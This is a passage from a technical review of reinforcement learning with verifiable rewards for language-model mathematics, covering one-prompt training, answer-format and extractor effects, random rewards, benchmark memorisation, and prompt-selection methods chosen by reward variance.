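A worked example in the prompt can have much the same effect as training. Wang and colleagues placed π1 and a solution written by the model itself before each test question, without changing the weights. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised MATH500 accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4% and the six-benchmark average from 22.4% to 37.4%. Training on π1 raised them to 79.2% and 40.2%, so the example alone produced 84% of training's gain in the average. The prompted model scored higher than the trained one on Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025.

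Other examples did far worse. With the four from Qwen's evaluation code, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 21.7%, slightly less than with no example. On the smaller model, putting π1 in the prompt achieved only 45% of the average gain from training. Training therefore adds something, especially for the smaller model, but much of the gain seems to be behaviour that the right context can also bring out.

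The context doesn't have to be about mathematics. The blog post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant piece of text improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. A model's score before reinforcement learning is therefore an unreliable baseline, and any gain measured from it depends partly on the wording of the instructions.

The entropy term alone had a similar but smaller effect. Four steps of training with it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score from 51.0% to 57.2%. The smaller model scored 8.8% on AIME 2024 with the entropy term alone, the same as with the format reward on π1. This is consistent with what Wang and colleagues suspect but did not test directly, that the entropy term mostly repairs format. However, the smaller model's average score was four points lower with the entropy term than with the format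 reward, so any format repair must be incomplete.

### Where the extractor looks

Outside mathematics, answer format can inflate a gain in another way, because the untrained model may put the right answer where the grading program does not check. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this on publicly released models that other groups had trained with RLVR, mostly on full mathematics datasets.

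Training raises Qwen2.5-7B's score on 500 ARC-Challenge questions by 30.6 points when the extractor reads only boxed answers. The gain is 9.8 points when the same responses are scored with Lyu's extractor, which also accepts answers clearly stated outside a box. For example, on a question about a runner's average speed, the base model ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s," while the trained model puts the letter B in a box. The box-only extractor marks the base model wrong and the trained model right, although both gave the same answer.

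Lyu pooled results from three multiple-choice benchmarks and four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. The average gain was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code but only 4.0 with Lyu's extractor, so 82% of the larger figure came from a change of format. The share was still 79% when the instructions explicitly asked for a boxed answer, and 77% when the responses were read by language models that shared no code with Lyu's extractor. On free-form mathematics, both models in a pair boxed nearly all their answers, and the format gain was close to zero. It was also close to zero for a model with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe.

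This matters for the claims that one-prompt training carries over to other subjects, because the ARC gains from π13 and the lead of Synthetic Prime both came from multiple-choice tests. Lyu found that the measured gain differed by a median of 15 points between public extractors applied to identical responses. The 82% may not hold for one-prompt runs, because Lyu's models were trained on many problems. But re-scoring the stored responses would show how much of the transfer is real, without new training.

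### How much depends on existing ability

*Mirage or Method?* asks when surprising results such as one-prompt training hold up, and proposes that they depend on model–task alignment, meaning how well the model can already do the task. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

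where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in sixteen attempts, pass@1 is 12.5%, but pass@8 is 77%. A high pass@k alongside a low pass@1 means that the model can find the answer and usually doesn't, which leaves a lot of room for training to make success more reliable.

*Mirage or Method?* trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on a single mathematics prompt or a single logic puzzle. The researchers chose one prompt of each kind by Wang and colleagues' variance ranking and drew others at random. The logic puzzles came from SynLogic, a collection of computer-generated puzzles of 35 types. Operation, one of the logic tests, is a category of KOR-Bench, which is designed to depend as little as possible on prior knowledge. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, with puzzles as the training prompts for the logic tests.

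| Model and test | Untrained | One selected | One random | Two random | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 58.7 | 63.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 69.2 | 60.4 | 67.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 30.5 | 33.1 | 38.6 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

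One selected prompt gave Qwen 81% of the full set's gain on MATH500 but no gain on SynLogic, where the full set raised accuracy by 41 points. Llama gained nothing on MATH500 from the selected prompt. Both models improved on Operation, where both had high pass@k from the start. This pattern fits the hypothesis and shows that the gain from a single prompt does not depend only on whether the model is Qwen.

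Failure to learn from the selected SynLogic puzzle is weak evidence about whether one prompt is enough, because accuracy on it began at zero and it would have given no signal at first. The researchers therefore tried two more puzzles, one that Qwen solved in five of sixteen attempts and another that it solved in one of sixteen. Both models soon learned these and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. These results are better evidence of a limit, and they contrast with mathematics, where training on a geometry problem improved performance in algebra more than in geometry.

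Training on the zero-accuracy puzzle lifted Qwen's Operation score from 27.2% to 69.2%. Either the model occasionally solved the puzzle during training, or much of the improvement did not require correct answers. Other runs with the same model support the second possibility. In training on the full set of puzzles, a random reward raised the Operation score to 53.6%, a reward for wrong answers raised it to 60.8%, and a method that only made the model more confident in its own output raised it to 67.2%.

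Training Llama on the full set raised its MATH500 score by only 6.1 points, so there was little gain for a single prompt to recover. The result reflects this model's response to RLVR more than the number of prompts.

The choice of prompt had a modest and inconsistent effect. The selected mathematics prompt beat one random prompt by 6.5 points on MATH500 and a pair of random prompts by 2.2, but the pair did slightly better on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On Counterfactual, another KOR-Bench category, Qwen scored 56.8% after training on two random puzzles and 38.4% after training on the selected one. Each figure comes from a single draw, so the experiment can rule out a large, dependable advantage for the ranking but not a small one.

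This study also independently checks the size of the format component. Training Qwen2.5-7B with a format reward on the full mathematics set brought it to 55.3% on MATH500, 9.9 points below the result of training on the selected prompt. Wang and colleagues found a gap of 7 to 9 points on a smaller model, using different software settings and shorter responses. However, the format reward's share of the selected prompt's gain differs between the two studies. It is about 60% here, probably because this model had fewer faults to repair.

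### Rewards that carry no information

Some of the strongest evidence that RLVR draws on existing abilities comes from rewards that have nothing to do with being right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR problems and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by a simulated coin toss. MATH500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points. Other rewards gave the following gains:

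| Reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answers, one prompt only | 26.0 |
| Wrong answers that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Presence of a box | 13.8 |

Training on a single prompt with a correct label scored 4.6 points higher than training on the whole dataset with random rewards. Random rewards also beat the format reward, so they must have changed something besides whether the model boxed its answers.

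Shao and colleagues identified one candidate, which they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves problems by writing Python and predicting the output, although it cannot run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH500 responses, and those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with spurious rewards, it did this in more than 90% of responses. Instructions or rewards that encouraged code also raised accuracy, which suggests that the style causes at least some of the improvement.

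By a rough calculation, greater use of code could explain just over half of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. The accuracies with and without code, weighted 65 to 35, give the untrained model's overall score of 49.4%. If every response used code and the accuracy of code responses stayed the same, the score would rise by 11.5 points to 60.9%. The rest of the gain came either from more accurate code responses, perhaps because more of them reached an answer, or from some other improvement.

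These effects rarely carried over to other model families. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards barely changed the performance of Llama and OLMo models or made it worse. They also trained ten models on one prompt for 100 steps and found the same split between families, with few exceptions. In *Mirage or Method?*, a random reward lowered Llama's MATH500 score from 32.5% to 26.8%.

When a coin toss decides the reward, good and bad responses have the same chance of a positive advantage, so their effects on the model should cancel out. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the model's consistent drift to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can move a probability. Training usually reuses the same rollouts for several updates in a row. Once a token's probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20%, a positive advantage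 stops pushing it up, and a matching limit applies to decreases.

Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.05. Its limits are 0.04 and 0.06, so updates in either direction soon stop. A token that starts at 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limits can stop only downward updates. Over many coin-toss rewards, the model therefore drifts towards what it was already likely to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes code.

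*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that this bias explains the gains, and describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing the entropy of the output, or how varied it is. As Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) summarise the alternative in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a more accurate model produces fewer wrong responses that can be rewarded by chance, so random rewards damage it less and are more likely to improve it.

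To test whether rollout quality alone explains the gains, Mao and colleagues took two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from soon after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen text. They trained both on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, sixteen times for each combination of model and rollouts. On rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. On rollouts from the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. Since both models trained on the same data, the difference between their gains must come from the models themselves. Better rollouts also helped, so the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* may be partly right.

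Results varied widely between runs. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average. Someone who ran this experiment once could easily conclude that random rewards help greatly or that they do nothing. Picking the best run by its test score also uses information about correctness that the rewards lacked, so the averages are more reliable.

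In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the question in each training prompt with random tokens. When they kept the surrounding instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, random rewards raised a checkpoint from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the entire prompt was random tokens, no run ever exceeded 23%. They saw the same pattern on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt can therefore be useful merely because it gets the model to do mathematics, which every mathematics problem in a dataset does.

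### Memorised test problems

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes memorization as an explanation for Qwen's gains. MATH500 and other benchmarks were public long before Qwen2.5, and the model may have seen them in pretraining. If so, training with any reward might make the model better at retrieving stored answers.

One test for this gives the model the opening of a benchmark question and checks whether it can continue the text word for word. In *Mirage or Method?*, Qwen2.5-7B was given the first 60% of each question and reproduced the rest exactly for 21.2% of MATH500 and 33.7% of AMC 2023. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8% and 0%. Neither model completed any Operation question. This is good evidence that many of the mathematics questions were in Qwen's training data. It is weaker evidence that Qwen had memorized the answers, and it does not show that RL training leads the model to recall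 them.

AIME 2025 helps test for memorisation because it took place after the training data for these models ended. Wang and colleagues found that training on π1 raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 11.7 points on AIME 2024 but only 4.1 on AIME 2025, and the smaller model's score by 8.7 and 2.5 points. Shao and colleagues found that incorrect and random rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, whereas all the substitutes for correct labels changed the AIME 2025 score by between −0.4 and +4.5. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but so would harder questions in 2025.

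*Reasoning or Memorization?* avoids that difficulty with RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic problems that a program generates, so no model can have seen them. Correct rewards improved performance on these problems, while random and inverted rewards did not. On this evidence, the benefit of spurious rewards depends on contaminated tests.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the model by tracking perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Over 150 steps of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the correct MATH500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The researchers interpret the Qwen result as the model taking a shortcut from the question to a stored answer, at the expense of general language modelling.

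They also copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see where the correct answers came from. Copying the activations of layers 18 to 20 restored much of the accuracy, and the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. They could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated benchmarks by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in this region.

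This work shows that researchers can locate and control the improvement. It is less certain that the improvement is memorisation, because Yan and colleagues treat questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. That group would also include questions that the model used to abandon halfway and now finishes. Perplexity did not fall comparably on their control, a newer benchmark called LiveMathBench, which partly answers this objection. Accuracy on LiveMathBench did rise slightly, on the same questions whichever reward they used, and the researchers attribute that rise to format and latent ability.

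Results on clean tasks suggest that memorisation is not the whole explanation. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on Operation by 26.4 points and Llama's by 8.8, with no sign that either model had seen the questions. Mao and colleagues also obtained gains from random rewards on newly generated word problems. These gains seem to contradict the RandomCalculation result, but the two studies used different models and kinds of problem. Mao and colleagues' runs also varied so widely that a few flat curves would not be surprising even where the average effect is positive.

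### Which explanations can hold together

Several of these accounts explain different things. Clipping may explain how an uninformative reward can push a model in one direction, and finished answers, code reasoning and stored solutions may be what the push brings out. Clipping could amplify all three in a model that has them, and do nothing useful for a model whose usual habits are poor. Model–task alignment is a broader account, because a high pass@k shows that the model can produce correct answers, whether it derives them or remembers them.

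The real disagreements are narrower, and different tests address them. Shao and colleagues and *Exploration vs Exploitation* disagree about the role of clipping, and training without the clip term would show whether it is necessary. Training different checkpoints on identical rollouts separates the effect of response quality from that of the model's state, and both turned out to matter. Testing on problems generated after pretraining separates recall from skill. Such tests have already ruled out the claim that random rewards help only on memorised benchmarks, but they haven't settled how much of Qwen's improvement on MATH500 is recall.

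For one-prompt training, a format reward separates the gain from finishing an answer from the gain from getting it right. It leaves 7 to 10 points on MATH500 unexplained, and these experiments do not show how much of that comes from better reasoning and how much from better recall. Operation is free of contamination, but the useful comparison there is with rewards that ignore correctness, and the selected puzzle beat the best of those by only two points.

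AIME 2025 is the closest thing to a clean mathematics test in the one-prompt runs. Wang and colleagues gave the model eight attempts at each of the 30 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got about 11 of the 240 attempts right before training, 9 after training on π1 with the format reward, and 17 after ordinary training on π1. The higher score after ordinary training is consistent with better reasoning, but it is only about eight more correct attempts than with the format reward. A larger set of newly written problems, with the format reward as the baseline, would give a much firmer estimate of what π1 adds.

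## Scoring prompts by reward variance

Measuring a prompt's standalone value takes a whole training run, so anyone choosing among thousands of prompts needs a score that takes less compute. Most selection methods use the variance of a prompt's rewards or a closely related measure, such as how near the pass rate is to one half. Simple algebra relates the variance to the size of the update.

### From pass rate to training signal

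Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above the mean and a wrong one lies p below it, so the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half.

A prompt's reward variance limits how fast training can raise its pass rate p. The gradient of p is the average of (r − p) × g over the model's possible responses, where r is a response's reward and g is the change in the weights that makes that response more likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of this average is at most the reward's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), times the root-mean-square length of g. A prompt with little variance therefore cannot have a large gradient, but one with high variance can still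 have a small gradient. For example, a coin-toss reward has a variance of 0.25 on every prompt, but the gradient is zero because the reward favours no answer over any other.

GRPO changes the relationship a little, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If p now stands for the share of right answers in one group, each right answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). The mean absolute advantage is

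p√((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p)√(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

For the egg problem, with two right answers in eight, this comes to 0.87, compared with 1 for an even split. The division raises the scores of very hard and very easy prompts relative to the maximum. A group with one right answer in ten gets 60% of the maximum, compared with 36% without the division.

That formula describes a group that already exists. A prompt with pass rate p gives a mixed group of G rollouts, one with both right and wrong answers, with probability

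1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The table combines the two formulas. Its fourth column gives the mean absolute advantage averaged over all possible groups of eight, counting unanimous groups as zero. Each row also applies to the pass rate 1 − p.

| Pass rate | Variance | Mixed group of 8 | Average signal, groups of 8 | Mixed group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% | 0.93 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 57% | 0.42 | 99.9% |
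| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 8% | 0.05 | 47% |

The average signal falls by a factor of 18 when the pass rate drops from 0.5 to 0.01. That is closer to the 25-fold fall in the variance, p(1 − p), than to the fivefold fall in 2√(p(1 − p)). The variance is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the expected strength of the signal with groups of eight. The last column shows that a prompt's usefulness also depends on how many attempts the training recipe allows.

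### A lower bound on training time

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the link between variance and gradient to prove a lower bound on training time. The theorem covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores each response. Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start of training. The time needed to raise the expected reward on any prompt by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3).

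Razin and colleagues show that low reward variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives of the objective small, so the gradient stays small for some time. A small initial gradient alone would not prove this, because it could grow quickly.

Because of the cube root, the bound depends only weakly on the variance. Replacing prompts that have a pass rate of 0.5 with prompts at 0.01 cuts the variance by a factor of 25 but raises the bound by a factor of only about 2.9. The result is also a lower bound, so it shows that training is slow when variance is low, but not that it is fast when variance is high. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas GRPO estimates the gradient from a few rollouts and rescales the rewards within each group. V is an average over the whole training set, so the theorem does not rank individual prompts.

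Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can give high reward variance for one language model and low variance for another, though only for a simplified model with a separate adjustable weight for every possible response. Similarly, a prompt's pass rate depends on both the prompt and the model.

A perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model more slowly than a very inaccurate one if the accurate one gives nearly equal rewards to the likely responses. Variance affects how fast the reward rises, but whether that rise is a real improvement depends on the reward's accuracy. When the sail problem had the wrong label 4, for example, its rewards varied enough to train on but reinforced a wrong answer.

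### Variance within a group and variance over a run

The ranking behind names like π1 and π1209 uses a different variance. A prompt's score is var(s₁, …, s_E), where s₁ to s_E are the model's accuracies on that prompt in successive epochs. Wang and colleagues motivate this score by citing earlier work on the importance of reward variance. But the argument above concerns differences between answers at one moment, while this score measures how much the pass rate changed over the run.

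The two can even work against each other. If m is a prompt's average pass rate over the whole run and pₜ its pass rate at time t, the law of total variance gives

m(1 − m) = average of pₜ(1 − pₜ) + variance of pₜ

The first term on the right is the average within-group variance and the second is the historical variance. Take three prompts with an average pass rate of one half, so that each has 0.25 to divide between the two terms:

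| Course of the pass rate | Within-group variance | Historical variance |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Even climb from 0 to 100% | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Sudden jump from 0 to 100% halfway | 0 | 0.25 |

The steady prompt gives the strongest signal throughout and has the lowest historical score. The prompt that jumps has the highest score, although all responses in its group received the same reward at every step. Training on other prompts must have taught the model to solve it.

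Sampling noise also makes the historical score less reliable. With eight rollouts per epoch, the measured accuracy on the steady prompt would have a variance of 0.25/8 = 0.031 by chance alone. That is more than a third of the true score of the prompt whose accuracy climbs evenly.

Wang and colleagues' fourteen single-prompt runs are a rough test of the ranking. The eight prompts from the top seventeen raised MATH500 accuracy by 32.4 points on average, and the two from the middle by 32.1. The four from the bottom raised it by 35.4, 18.0, 9.0 and 36.2 points. The 36.2-point gain came from the lowest-ranked prompt, π1209, and was larger than the second-ranked prompt's gain of 34.6 points.

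Across all fourteen runs, the rank correlation between historical variance and gain is about 0.2. It falls to about −0.1 without π1207 and π1208, the two prompts on which the model almost never earned a reward. Fourteen runs are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but on this evidence the score does little more than help avoid prompts the model can't solve. Wang and colleagues warn that it is not necessarily the best criterion for choosing a single prompt. The main evidence for the score is still the earlier result that the sixteen top-ranked prompts did better than sixteen random ones.

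The bottom of the ranking also mixes very different prompts. It includes π1207, π1208 and π1209, the last of which is a garbled question about where the tangent to the 2023rd derivative of xeˣ crosses the x-axis. A later study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually solves π1209. A flat accuracy curve can mean that a model always fails, nearly always succeeds, or succeeds half the time without improving. Distinguishing these cases requires the current pass rate.

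### Discarding groups after generation

The simplest way to find a prompt's current pass rate is to generate rollouts and check how many pass. *DAPO* does this in a method called dynamic sampling, which then discards groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail. With groups of eight, dynamic sampling needs an average of 14 rollouts to get one usable group from a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, and about 103 from a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01.

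*DAPO* reports that dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy in less training. It also argues that the additional rollouts need not slow training, because when a system waits for every response, the few longest take up most of the time. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, however, dynamic sampling used about twice as many rollouts as ordinary GRPO and took 53% longer on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 36% longer on a 7-billion-parameter one. It raised average accuracy by 1.0 and 0.4 points, respectively.

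Learnability sampling, due to Foster and colleagues, also scores prompts after generation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, describe it as oversampling prompts and dropping the less informative ones according to their observed accuracy. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is that accuracy, so the method favours prompts near one half, whereas dynamic sampling treats a group with one right answer in eight the same as an even split. Learnability's finer ranking relies on a noisy estimate. With eight rollouts, a prompt with a true pass rate of one half gets two or fewer successes about one time in seven.

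*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that filtering shifts training towards a narrow band of medium difficulty, because a fixed group size makes hard prompts look as if they had no signal and dynamic sampling then discards most of them. Its method keeps generating responses to hard prompts to give them a better chance of producing a success. In the earlier table, for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01, going from 8 to 64 rollouts raised the chance of a mixed group from 8% to 47%.

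Other methods also vary the number of rollouts per prompt. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes VIGOR, which runs a few rollouts per prompt, then gives the rest of the budget to prompts with higher variance. VIGOR reached its target accuracy in mathematics with 2.3 times fewer rollouts. For agents that act over many steps, *Selective Rollout* (2026) proposes stopping a group of rollouts partway if they have hardly diverged, since they will probably end with the same reward.

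### Predicting the pass rate beforehand

A selector that could predict a prompt's pass rate would avoid generating unusable groups. GRESO makes a yes-or-no prediction from each prompt's past rewards. If a prompt's groups were unanimous in recent epochs, GRESO usually skips it but sometimes tries it again. According to the survey, GRESO made generation 2.4 times faster and used up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts without losing accuracy.

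*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoPPS, which estimates the pass rate itself. MoPPS represents uncertainty about each prompt's pass rate with a Beta distribution, whose parameters α and β work like counts of successes and failures. The mean of the distribution is α/(α + β). A prompt the model has never tried starts with α = β = 1, which makes every pass rate equally likely.

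After a group of G rollouts with S successes, the update is

α ← λα + (1 − λ) + S
β ← λβ + (1 − λ) + G − S

The discount λ, between 0 and 1, gives older results less weight because the model has changed since they were collected. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the model solves a new prompt in two of eight attempts. Then α = 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 3 and β = 0.5 + 0.5 + 6 = 7, so the estimated pass rate is 3/10, or 30%. In the next eight attempts, the model succeeds five times, so α = 1.5 + 0.5 + 5 = 7 and β = 3.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 7, and the estimate rises to 50%. Without the discount, the estimate would be 8/18, or 44%.

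To choose a batch, MoPPS draws a random pass rate from each prompt's distribution and takes the prompts whose draws are closest to a medium-difficulty target. This is Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance using known options against testing uncertain ones. MoPPS almost never selects a prompt with a narrow distribution around 5%, but it sometimes selects an untried prompt.

On Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target, MoPPS learned 1.8 times faster than uniform sampling. It also matched dynamic sampling with 21% of the rollouts. Its gain in final accuracy over uniform sampling has varied between studies. Liang and colleagues measured 0.9 and 0.6 points on two models, while *MaPP* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 1.2 and 4.0 points on three.

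*MaPP* keeps the same Beta distribution of pass rates but scores a prompt by its chance of producing a mixed group, averaged over that distribution. After the two successes in eight, the score is 87%, compared with 94% if the formula used only the estimated pass rate of 30%. An untried prompt scores 78%, so the method discounts uncertain prompts without excluding them.

Ren and colleagues also show that prompt selection has a limit, because the same answer to even a well-chosen prompt can receive very different advantages by chance. In a group of eight answers, a right answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only right one, +1 if it is one of four and +0.38 if it is one of seven. Their method replaces each advantage with its average over the groups that might have occurred. On Qwen3-4B, this change alone raised the average score on two mathematics benchmarks from 58.8 to 63.3. Their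 prompt selection alone raised it to 62.1, and the two together raised it to 65.2.

Keeping a separate record for each prompt gives the selector no information about prompts it has never tried, and in *MaPP*'s version of the update, the record of an unselected prompt stays fixed while the model changes. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GPS, which instead trains one small network on the results of all prompts, so that success on one problem changes the prediction for similar ones. GPS favours prompts with predicted pass rates near one half and adds a bonus for batches whose prompts differ from each other and from the previous batch. Removing this diversity bonus substantially lowered accuracy on Countdown, which suggests that scoring prompts one at a time leaves out useful information about the batch.

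GPS roughly matched dynamic sampling's accuracy with up to 69% fewer rollouts. On a 7-billion-parameter model, GPS scored 67.4 on average, compared with 67.0 for dynamic sampling and 65.5 for uniform sampling. Training took 49 hours with GPS, 77 with dynamic sampling and 40 with uniform sampling. GPS took longer than uniform sampling because the model learned to write longer responses.

LEEPS shares information between prompts more directly. It divides prompts into an exploit group, whose latest rollouts had mixed results, and an explore group, which are either untried or had rollouts that all gave the same result. It samples from the exploit group in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It estimates the pass rate of each prompt in the explore group from prompts with similar internal representations in the model. The share of the batch drawn from each group is set to meet a target,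 such as 90% of prompts giving mixed results. If 95% of recent exploit prompts and 60% of recent explore prompts gave mixed results, about one seventh of the batch would come from the explore group.

Liang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math to compare these methods with DPS, a predictor that models each prompt as moving between unsolved, partly solved and solved states. The table gives average accuracy (%) over six mathematics benchmarks.

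| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B | Rollouts | Accuracy, 7B | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform GRPO | 37.0 | 573,000 | 45.2 | 369,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 38.0 | 1,260,000 | 45.6 | 768,000 |
| MoPPS | 38.0 | 573,000 | 45.8 | 369,000 |
| DPS | 38.2 | 573,000 | 45.8 | 369,000 |
| LEEPS | 39.2 | 573,000 | 47.5 | 369,000 |

The predictors match or slightly exceed dynamic sampling with about half as many rollouts. Differences between the predictors are less reliable, because about three-quarters of LEEPS's lead over DPS on the larger model comes from AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, which together have 70 problems. MoPPS covered more prompts than DPS but wasted more rollouts early on. DPS kept its share of mixed groups high by returning to a small set of prompts, so a selector can do well on the variance criterion while using little of the dataset.

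Predicting the variance itself seems feasible. *CERO* (2026) compared its predictions with the rewards of 32,000 later groups and found a correlation of 0.97. But this correlation was calculated from seven averages over prompts with similar predictions, so it is weak evidence of accuracy for any one prompt. *Where Groups Split* (2026) applies the formula for mixed groups at the group size the run will use. Its selector improved on uniform GRPO in mathematics and logic with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and it also worked in combination with dynamic sampling.

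Kim and colleagues estimate the pass rate as a by-product of a different training algorithm. Their model learns to produce answers in proportion to a target distribution, which requires a learned normalising constant Z for each prompt. They prove that the pass rate is approximately β log Z, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The approximation omits a term that stayed below 0.004 in their runs. Choosing prompts with estimated pass rates near one half and replaying some earlier correct answers improved AIME results by up to a relative 29.1% over GRPO. The gain reflects the algorithm and the replay as well as the choice of prompts.

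These comparisons all come from papers that introduce a new selector. That is one reason to take seriously the null result in DataFlex-RL's controlled comparison, which a later section discusses.

### Adding entropy

Prompts with the same pass rate can still differ in how much they change the model. Wu and colleagues sorted prompts by difficulty and by the average per-token entropy of the model's responses, then measured the size of each prompt's gradient, adjusted for response length. Gradients grew with entropy at every difficulty level and were largest for medium-difficulty prompts at every entropy level. The paper's "moving edge" is the set of prompts with medium difficulty and high entropy, and this set changes as the model learns.

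Their selector, HIVE, locates this region in two stages. The first uses old records, which requires no extra compute. A prompt's score falls with every consecutive unanimous group, down to a floor of 0.01, and rises with the entropy of its most recent responses. If the multiplier for unanimous groups is 0.5, three in a row reduce that part of the score to 0.125.

The second stage checks the surviving prompts against the current model. To avoid generating responses, HIVE measures how uncertain the model is about the words of the question and keeps the half of the prompts with the higher entropy. This takes 0.82 seconds per step, less than 0.4% of the total time. Question entropy is an indirect measure, since a model might be unsure how a question will be worded but quite sure of the answer. Wu and colleagues prove that it ranks two prompts correctly with high probability if question entropy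 and response entropy are close to linearly related and the prompts differ enough.

The clearest benefit is that training takes less compute. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HIVE used 3.9 million rollouts and took 86 hours in total, compared with 6.3 million rollouts and 112 hours for GRESO, and 13.1 million rollouts and 198 hours for dynamic sampling. On the four smaller models, HIVE used only 6% to 19% fewer rollouts than GRESO.

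HIVE's average accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter model was 59.7%, compared with 57.8% for dynamic sampling. Nearly all of the difference comes from MATH500, where HIVE scored 93.0% and dynamic sampling 82.9%. GRESO scored 93.2% on the same test, but no method in Liang and colleagues' experiments brought this model above 82%. The two high scores therefore need an explanation before they can count as evidence for either selector. On the other models, HIVE scored within a point of dynamic sampling.

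### An easy prompt paired with a hard one

All these scores rank prompts of medium difficulty highest. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Variance* that when only a few prompts are available, the most useful events are rare successes on hard prompts and rare failures on easy ones. In a group of eight answers, a lone success or failure has an advantage seven times as large in magnitude as that of each other answer, so it gives the model a strong example to imitate or avoid.

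Pang and colleagues tested candidate prompts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and chose a hard one, p12, with a pass rate near 1/8 and an easy one, π1209, with a pass rate near 7/8. The hard prompt is an AIME 2025 problem about finding the area of a region in a plane. Every update used both prompts, with eight rollouts each, for up to 500 steps. The comparison run used π1 and π2, the two prompts with the highest historical variance.

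Pang and colleagues also changed the algorithm to Weighted GRPO, which gives a right answer a reward of +1 and a wrong one −λ, with λ = 100, then computes advantages as usual. The next table gives results as percentages, with p12 removed from the AIME test. The last pair in the table is one of several more that they report in an appendix.

| Training prompts and algorithm | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@8 | MATH500, pass@1 |
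|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 21.5 | 45.8 |
| π1 and π2, GRPO | 3.6 | 16.8 | 67.5 |
| π1209 and p12, GRPO | 2.9 | 16.3 | 58.3 |
| π1209 and p12, Weighted GRPO | 5.1 | 22.2 | 65.6 |
| π1033 and p29, Weighted GRPO | 10.2 | 27.7 | 75.5 |
| All 1,209 prompts, GRPO | 10.4 | 25.2 | 76.2 |

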